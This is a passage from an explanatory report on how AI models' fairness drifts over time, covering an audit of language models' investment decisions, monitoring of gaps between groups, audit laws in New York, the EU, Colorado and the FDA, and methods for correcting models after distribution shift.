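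Facchini tested models from four providers in September 2025 and from five in September and October 2026, making 248,400 calls over 13 months. Only one of the four original models, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name after a year. The table shows how some founder characteristics affected the amount this model invested, in standard deviations.

| Characteristic | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
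|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| Woman | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| French name, compared with a White American one | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with a US one | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with a US one | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite university fell from about €17,000 in September 2025 to €13,000 in September 2026. The prompts were identical both times, so the change was in the model rather than its inputs. This is not covariate shift, and a drift detector that compared only the inputs would not have detected it.

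"The model" here means whatever system OpenAI served under the name GPT-4.1. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had replaced the model or only changed how it ran. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter an unchanged model's output, but it does not record a specific change to GPT-4.1 during the study.

A joint test of nine effects found evidence of a change in the overall pattern (p = 0.005), but no single effect was clearly different once Facchini allowed for the small number of founder names (36) and for testing nine effects. The 2025 records lack the provider's statement of which model answered, so the model's identity has to be inferred from the saved code. Because Facchini repeated the 2026 test only once, the normal variation between runs is uncertain. The elite-university effect moved by 0.10 over the year and by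 0.01 over the five weeks between the 2026 tests.

Another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, changed more in five weeks. Its elite-university effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October 2026. The increase passed the stricter test, but Facchini still could not say whether it was lasting or noise.

#### What happened to the replacements

Providers had retired two of the other original models, and a hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service Facchini used. Their successors and OpenAI's newer model all showed a different overall pattern of effects from the originals. Facchini tested only the two OpenAI models on the same day, so the other comparisons involve a year's gap as well as a change of model.

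DeepSeek's newer model funded founders from elite universities 33 percentage points more often than other founders, up from 7 points with the original model. But among founders who received money, the difference in the average amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the preference had weakened.

The preference for elite universities was positive in all 16 runs that used the original pitch, so a finding about its direction would have held for 13 months, but a finding about its size would not. An elite education is not a legally protected characteristic, and Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair.

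Customers may get little warning of such changes. The providers' stated notice periods for retiring a standard model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral promised six months' notice but gave three for the models in the study, although OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in its changelog, so customers who only called the model would not have seen the announcement.

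Facchini recommends that organisations use fixed model versions where possible, record which version answered each request, and repeat the audit when a provider announces that it is retiring or redirecting a version. These steps would catch announced changes, but an organisation would also have to rerun a fixed set of test cases, as Facchini did, to catch unannounced ones.

### Measuring the gap continuously

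An organisation can track the gap with every new batch of cases instead of repeating an audit at long intervals. *KAISEN* tests this approach for clinical risk models. All its patients are synthetic, so the results show how a monitor behaves when the right answer is known, not how well it would work in a hospital.

The monitor compares patients who are uninsured or on Medicaid (the US public programme for people with low incomes) with patients who have commercial insurance. For each batch of 1,200 patients, it calculates the gaps between the two groups' true positive rates and false positive rates, and takes the larger gap. A CUSUM chart, the running score described earlier, then adds up how far this gap exceeds its normal level. Eight initial batches set that level and the alarm threshold.

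The researchers simulated 16 diseases in three cohorts each, for a total of 48 runs of 40 batches. From the 20th batch on, they lowered the model's scores for patients in the disadvantaged group who had the condition. The threshold is measured in standard deviations of the gap during the initial batches.

| Alarm threshold | Changes detected | Average delay | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
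|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1,800 patients | 59 | 10 batches |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 3,000 patients | 27 | 21 batches |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 3,400 patients | 11 | 52 batches |

With a higher threshold, the monitor raised far fewer false alarms, but it missed a few more changes and took longer to detect the others. The true delay would be longer than the table shows, because the averages leave out the runs in which the monitor never detected the change and because the monitor needs true outcomes, which take time to arrive.

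The errors depended much more on the cohort than on the disease. At a threshold of 6, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The cohort with most of the misses had the most variable gap at the start, so the monitor set a higher threshold for it, which made the later change harder to detect. A hospital that copied another hospital's alarm settings could get far more false alarms or missed changes than it expected.

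Repeated measurement also does little to reveal gaps when groups are too small. *KAISEN* divided patients in 15 ways, such as by race, income or housing. In 12 of them, the smallest group had too few patients with the condition for the test to reliably detect a gap as large as the one measured. For age, the average gap was 11 points, but the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. A monitor that reports no significant gap should therefore state how large a gap it could have reliably detected.

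### What the rules require

Laws on automated decisions differ in whether they require an assessment to use data from the people the system serves, and in when they require a new one.

#### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has the most explicit audit requirement of the rules compared here. Since July 2023, employers in the city can use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rates and impact ratios described earlier, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so a tool cannot fail the audit.

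The city's rules call for audits to use historical data from employers' use of the tool. An employer may rely on data from other employers if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, but the published summary must explain why and describe where the test data came from. Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

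An audit can therefore meet the rules but reveal little about how a tool treats one employer's applicants. Suppose ten employers with equal numbers of applicants pool their data. At nine of them the tool selects 50% of women and 50% of men, and at the tenth it selects 30% of women and 50% of men. The pooled impact ratio is 0.96, but the tenth employer's ratio is 0.6. The large study of hiring tools described earlier found the same problem when data were pooled across job positions.

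The rules require a new audit only after a year has passed, even if the tool has a new version or the applicants change in the meantime. All the notice periods for model retirement that Facchini examined were shorter than a year, so a provider could announce a model's retirement and shut it down while an employer's audit was still valid.

The city has also enforced the law weakly. A New York State Comptroller review published in December 2025 called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's consumer protection department had found one. The department had particular trouble identifying employers that did not disclose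 their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's statement, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Providers must also take account of the place and setting where they intend the system to be used. These requirements concern the population a provider expects, which may differ from the people the system is later used on. For example, a lender's marketing campaign could bring in applicants the provider did not expect.

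After release, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, which should include its performance for the people it actually serves. Before release, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this check itself, so it is not an independent audit. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A change in the population does not modify the system, so by itself it would require a response under the monitoring duty but not a new assessment.

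These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready. Slovenia's communications regulator says in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the rules for the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, which confirms that the change covers credit assessment, employment and education. The rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

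The amendment also makes it easier to measure gaps between groups. The original Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may process such data only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. A lender that buys its model could therefore have a legal basis for processing the group labels it needs for its own audit.

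Facchini points out a remaining gap for high-risk systems built on another company's language model. The company that sells the system must monitor it, but the model's provider decides when the model changes. As Facchini reads the Act, it sets no notice period for such changes.

#### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have required annual impact assessments and reasonable care from companies that build or use high-risk AI. The new law requires neither, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

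Colorado's new law covers technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as lending, employment, housing and health care. Its official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists no duty to audit, and therefore no rule on which population an audit must cover or what would require a new one. From 1 January 2027, developers must tell the organisations that use a system about its intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and material updates. Consumers who receive an adverse decision can correct false data and ask for human review.

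The duty to report updates could help with the problem Facchini found, because a lender would learn that its model had changed and could order a new audit. It would not help if only the applicants changed. As of May 2026, a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could still delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

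#### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and a company generally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance, and changes that follow the plan do not need another review. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommends that such a plan describe the intended changes, the tests each must pass, and their benefits and risks. It also recommends data that represent the device's intended patients. As in the EU, these patients may differ from those a particular hospital treats.

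The FDA's plan resembles Ajarra and Basu's setting, in which an auditor approves possible replacement models before the owner chooses one. But the FDA's plan can require a test of each new version, so the company doesn't have to prove in advance that every possible version is acceptable.

| Rule | Must the assessment use the people actually served? | What makes a new one necessary? |
|---|---|---|
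| New York City, Local Law 144 | Not always, because data from other employers or test data can be enough | A year since the last audit |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for stand-alone systems | Test data must suit the intended population, while monitoring covers actual use | A substantial modification |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | No audit required | Nothing, but developers must report material updates |
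| FDA rules and guidance | Data should represent the intended patients | A significant change outside an approved plan |

None of these rules requires a new audit just because the population has changed, as it did in the lender's campaign. New York's yearly audit would eventually use more recent data, but it covers only hiring and does not measure error rates.

### Where hardly anyone publishes audits

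Much of the world has few published audit findings that could go out of date. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counted independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. It found fewer than 20 from the past ten years, or about 10 to 15 under the strictest definition, and no full published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

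The count comes from Eticas, which carries out such audits and would benefit from more demand for them. It also leaves out unpublished work, including two audits by Eticas. One examined a national system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children for welfare risks. It found that the model worked in practice as a poverty detector and often scored children from populations missing from its training data.

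Some published audits show what happens when a system is used on a new population. Three studies in India tested commercial face and speech recognition services and found that they performed much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks. These services can change without notice, so the results may no longer describe the current versions.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the main obstacle is a lack of funded demand, since auditing capacity grows where someone requires audits and pays for them. They want development banks and charitable funders to make independent evaluation a condition of their money. Funding would not guarantee access to the systems, however. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link people's records, but was unable to get access and published its method and human rights findings instead.

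## Does retraining or correcting a model restore fairness?

When an audit finds a gap, the obvious response is to retrain the model on recent data. The table shows how retraining would affect group B under each of the four explanations considered earlier, assuming that the lender knows the outcomes of refused as well as approved applicants and approves anyone more likely than not to repay.

| What happened | Error rate now | After retraining |
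|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 15% | 15% |
| Campaign and recession | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Label shift | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Software fault | 36% | 36%, or 19% with separate predictions for group B |

In the first three cases, most applicants with the common profile repay and most with the rare one don't, so the retrained model makes the same decisions as before. After the software fault, 67% of the group B applicants whose records show the rare profile would repay. A model with separate predictions for group B would approve them and cut the error rate to 19%. A model that ignored group membership would still refuse them, because including group A lowers the repayment rate for that profile to 48%. Repairing the records would return the error rate to its original 9%.

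Importance weights help when a model has to trade accuracy on some profiles for accuracy on others. The lender's model does not have to, so weights would not change its decisions either. Retraining helps when the relation between inputs and outcome has changed enough to alter decisions. Neither method is designed to reduce the gap between groups, and in the veterans' hospitals some updates left a wider gap than no update did. Other methods are designed to make a model both accurate and fair in the target population, and they differ mainly in what developers have to know about that population.

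### Without any cases from the target

In their 2021 paper, Singh and colleagues leave out inputs whose link to the outcome is likely to change. Their example is a model that diagnoses flu from age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Some sites measure temperature and others ask patients to report it, so its link to flu varies. In simulations, a model without temperature stayed accurate when the site changed, but its equalised odds gap was larger until the researchers added a fairness constraint to its training.

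To choose the inputs, developers draw a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and mark what may differ between places. They then look for the most accurate set of inputs that meets two conditions:

- Given these inputs, the chance of the outcome is the same everywhere.
- The inputs keep their distribution within each group (for demographic parity) or within each combination of group and outcome (for equalised odds).

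If the graph is right, a model that meets the fairness constraint in the source also meets it in the target. For demographic parity or equal true positive rates, Singh and colleagues prove that the model also has the lowest worst-case error of any fair model. If no set of inputs qualifies, the method returns no model. This would happen after the lender's campaign, because the second condition fails if the inputs include the profile, since group B's profiles have changed, and the first fails if they don't, since group B's repayment rate has changed.

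Singh and colleagues tested the method by predicting kidney injury in about 24,000 intensive care patients. They removed half the women from the training data and deleted one blood test from half the target records. In a model that left out that test, adding a fairness constraint cut the largest equalised odds violation by 47% and lowered a measure of predictive performance by 0.8%. The researchers had created both shifts and knew which input to drop, but a hospital might not know this.

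Shifty, a family of algorithms from 2022, requires developers to know each group's share of the target population, exactly or within a range. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), developers can train the model by any method on one part of their data. They then use the other part and the group shares to calculate an upper limit on unfairness that holds with high confidence. If the limit is too high, Shifty returns no model.

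If only the shares of groups A and B change, the gap between them stays the same even without the guarantee. The guarantee matters when the share of some other group changes. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men at every age, 60% of younger women and 40% of older women, and half the applicants of each age are women. If older people's share of applicants rises from 20% to 60%, the gap in approval rates between men and women grows from 4 percentage points to 12.

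Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the original experiments. Their results supported Shifty's fairness guarantee, but they could not confirm that Shifty provides it without losing accuracy.

The method in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* needs only a range for the groups' shares. It trains 30 logistic regressions, each on data reweighted to a different mix of groups, and combines them so that the overall selection rate stays close to a chosen level across the range. A model can keep the rate close to that level only if it selects both groups at similar rates, so the guarantee also limits the demographic parity gap.

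The researchers trained the model on income data from California and tested it in 11 other states with different racial mixes. Its selection rate stayed closer to the chosen level than the competing methods' rates did, with generally similar or better accuracy. This comparison favours the new method because most of its competitors aim only to reduce the gap. The rate still varied somewhat, which is consistent with the states differing in more than their racial mix. On the Adult data, the method lost more accuracy than its competitors when the goal was demographic parity. When the goal was equal true positive rates, all methods had accuracies within half a percentage point of each other.

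### With unlabelled cases from the target

In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) train a model against the worst plausible outcomes. Their method is a game in which one player chooses predictions for the new cases to minimise the loss plus a penalty for unfairness. The other player chooses outcome probabilities for the same cases to maximise that total, but those probabilities must reproduce certain averages from the labelled source data. Without the fairness penalty, the model predicts 50% for a kind of applicant absent from the source data, because that data provides no evidence either way.

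Rezaei and colleagues designed this as an alternative to importance weighting, which they consider too fragile even for small shifts. One of their arguments is wrong. They state that if source and target are normal distributions with equal spread and slightly different averages, the average weight in the target is infinite. If the averages differ by d standard deviations, it is in fact e^(d²), which leaves an effective sample size of:

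n_eff ≈ n × e^(−d²)

Weighting one such input becomes impractical only when the shift is large. A shift of one standard deviation leaves 37% of the sample, while a shift of three leaves about 0.01%.

Havaldar and colleagues' method needs only a few unlabelled cases from the new data. A common way to reduce gaps between groups without outcome labels is to train the model to represent both groups similarly. Havaldar and colleagues show why this fails when only one group's inputs change. Matching the groups on the new data places group B's new applicants in the same region of the representation as group A's. But the labelled cases in that region all come from group A, because group B's earlier applicants had different inputs and are represented elsewhere. The model's predictions for group B's new applicants are then based on what it learned from group A.

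Their method keeps the matching and adds a term that rewards confident predictions on the target cases. It learns each case's weight during training, so it doesn't have to estimate how common each input is. But a model can be confident and wrong. Like Rezaei and colleagues' method, this one also assumes that P(Y|X, G) has not changed.

### Adjusting the cut-offs, step by step

Asiaee and Aryan adjust an existing model's decisions to restore demographic parity after label shift within groups. Suppose label shift does explain how the lender's new applicants differ, and the lender wants to approve equal shares of both groups.

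1. **Measure the old rates.** In the source data, the lender approved 93.8% of the group B applicants who would repay and 21.1% of those who would default. Under label shift, these rates have not changed.
2. **Estimate the new base rate.** The lender now approves 50% of group B, so 0.50 = p × 0.938 + (1 − p) × 0.211. This gives p = 40%, down from 81%.
3. **Correct the scores.** The odds of repayment in group B have fallen to 15% of their former value, so the lender multiplies every group B applicant's odds by 0.15. The chance of repayment falls from 95% to 75% for the common profile and from 25% to 5% for the rare one.
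4. **Choose the cut-offs.** For each of several approval rates, the lender finds the cut-off that produces it in each group. It then picks the rate with the lowest estimated error.

The best approval rate here is 90%, which leaves group A's decisions unchanged. In group B, the lender would approve everyone with the common profile and four fifths of those with the rare one, assuming the latter's scores differ slightly, so that a cut-off can divide them. The demographic parity gap closes, but group B's error rate rises from 15% to 51%, mostly because the lender approves people who will default.

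Asiaee and Aryan's own examples were less extreme. In simulated data, the demographic parity gap was 10.6 points without correction, 2.3 points with new cut-offs alone and 2.0 points with the full method. Step 3 adds little because it does not change the order of scores within a group, so the same people are approved at any given approval rate. The full method reduced accuracy by about 2% and raised the equalised odds gap from 3 to 15 points.

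The method cut the demographic parity gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 on Adult data resampled to create label shift, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. When the groups' base rates moved closer together, the gap fell from 14.9 points to 0.4 and accuracy fell by half a point.

### When the assumption is wrong

| Remedy | What developers need to know about the target | What must stay the same | Guarantee |
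|---|---|---|---|
| Stable inputs (Singh and colleagues) | Which causal relations may change | The relations the graph marks as stable | Fairness carries over, or no model |
| Shifty | Group shares, or limits on them | Everything within each group | Gap below a limit with high confidence, or no model |
| Stability training (*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*) | A range of group shares | Everything within each group, for demographic parity | Selection rate near a chosen level |
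| Worst-case outcomes (Rezaei and colleagues) | Unlabelled cases with groups | P(Y\|X, G) | Best worst-case result, but no fixed limit on the gap |
| Confidence and matching (Havaldar and colleagues) | A few unlabelled cases with groups | P(Y\|X, G) | An approximation of the target loss, but no fixed limit on the gap |
| New cut-offs (Asiaee and Aryan) | Unlabelled cases with groups | P(X\|Y, G) | Demographic parity, apart from sampling error |

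Choosing the wrong row can leave a gap uncorrected. Under label shift within groups, equalised odds carries over and needs no correction. A lender that assumed label shift when the campaign was the real cause would do nothing about its true positive rates, even though the gap between them had grown from 3 to 18 percentage points.

Some corrections still partly work despite the mistake. The new cut-offs would still equalise approval rates after the campaign, because approvals depend only on inputs. But the lender would think that 40% of group B could repay when the true figure was 60%, and would expect an error rate of 51% when it was actually 35%. In a compound shift like the one in dermatology, all the assumptions in the table may fail.

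### Comparative tests

In *Is it Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2024) compared seven fairness methods on five datasets whose inputs changed over time. Combining these methods with standard models gave 22 fairness-aware models, and none stayed both fair and accurate across datasets and measures. The models' rankings also changed, and for one university course, the model that initially had the largest demographic parity gap had the smallest during the COVID-19 pandemic.

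The size of a shift was also a poor guide to its effect. In another course, the groups' inputs changed by more unequal amounts during the pandemic than before it, but one model's equalised odds gap was smaller, at 5 points compared with 7 before. Unfairness was still greater in that course than in a bank fraud dataset where the most important inputs had barely changed. One method that penalises unfairness during training did consistently well on the bank data, but this was an easy test because the data drifted so little.

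Deho and colleagues assumed that P(Y|X) stayed the same, which is doubtful for the courses because the pandemic probably changed the relationship between students' online activity and their chance of passing. The two courses also had fewer than 1,500 students each, and the drift in the two other datasets was artificial.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested one widely used tool that sets a separate cut-off for each group. It covered eight evaluations, in areas including criminal justice, lending and education, with two or three models in each. The test cases came from the same populations as the training data, so the results show how well the correction works before any shift.

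| Demographic parity gap before correction | Models | Gap shrank | Gap grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Five of the 14 models in the first row used the same law school data, so the row provides less evidence than 14 independent results would. Four of the five failures in that row came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included only one Native American defendant, so that group's selection rate could only be 0% or 100%. The correction appeared to widen one COMPAS model's gap from 54.5 points to 71.4 when all groups were included, but it narrowed the gap from 38.5 points to 18.7 among groups with at least 30 test cases.

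The fifth failure involved a random forest that predicted students' results. The model had fitted its training cases perfectly, so its scores on those cases were a poor basis for choosing cut-offs. Using them widened the gap from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla chose the cut-offs on separate cases, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

A corrected model can also reach parity by treating everyone worse. On the Lending Club data, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, but predicted defaults rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group. Only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Part of the rise may have occurred because the correction tool was set up to balance accuracy on defaulters and repayers, while the uncorrected model was not. Narla did not separate this effect from that of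 the fairness correction.

### Should each group get its own correction?

Correcting each group separately can address a change that affects only one group. After the software fault, only separate predictions for group B reduced the lender's errors. An update based on everyone's data mostly reflects the largest group, as may have happened in the veterans' hospitals. New cut-offs also work on a model that an organisation has bought and cannot retrain.

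Setting a separate cut-off for each group requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, but credit models are usually not allowed to use race or gender. Two applicants with the same records could also get different decisions, which some people would consider unfair. Small groups provide too little data to set a reliable cut-off. Even a good cut-off may not last. When researchers moved a corrected intensive care model to heart units, the correction widened the gap between groups.

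Separate cut-offs for each group also can't supply missing information. After the campaign, the lender's rule is already the most accurate one for both groups. To equalise the error rates at 15% with cut-offs alone, the lender would have to refuse about 9% of group A's applicants despite their common profile. This would not benefit group B, and 95% of the people refused would have repaid.

A reasonable order is to check for faulty records and missing inputs first, then consider separate cut-offs if a gap remains. Narla's results suggest leaving the model unchanged if the gap was small to begin with, though only three models support that advice and one contradicts it.

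### When to collect data, limit the model or withdraw it

More cases from the affected group help when the model has seen too few of them to predict well. If the source data contains nobody from that group, as in the heart failure data that included only men, no correction can replace the missing cases. More data on applicants with the same two recorded profiles would not help the lender, because it would only confirm that a quarter of those with the rare profile repay.

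Better inputs could help. Suppose monthly cash-flow records identify 30% of applicants with the rare profile as likely to repay, and 75% of those identified do repay. The error rate for the rare profile would fall from 25% to 10%. Group A's error rate would then be 5.5% and group B's 7.5%, so the gap would shrink from 8 percentage points to 2, with both groups still treated the same way.

Until it has such data, the lender could use the model only for applicants with the common profile, where its error rate is 5% in both groups, and have loan officers review the rest. That would send half of group B to review but only a tenth of group A, so most of the delay would fall on group B. The officers would also need information beyond the existing records to make fewer mistakes than the model.

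Withdrawing a model makes sense when its errors are serious and the alternative is better for the people affected. Closing the gap in error rates between groups is not enough to justify it. If the lender went back to loan officers who erred on 20% of applicants in each group, the gap would disappear, but the error rate would rise from 7% to 20% for group A and from 15% to 20% for group B.
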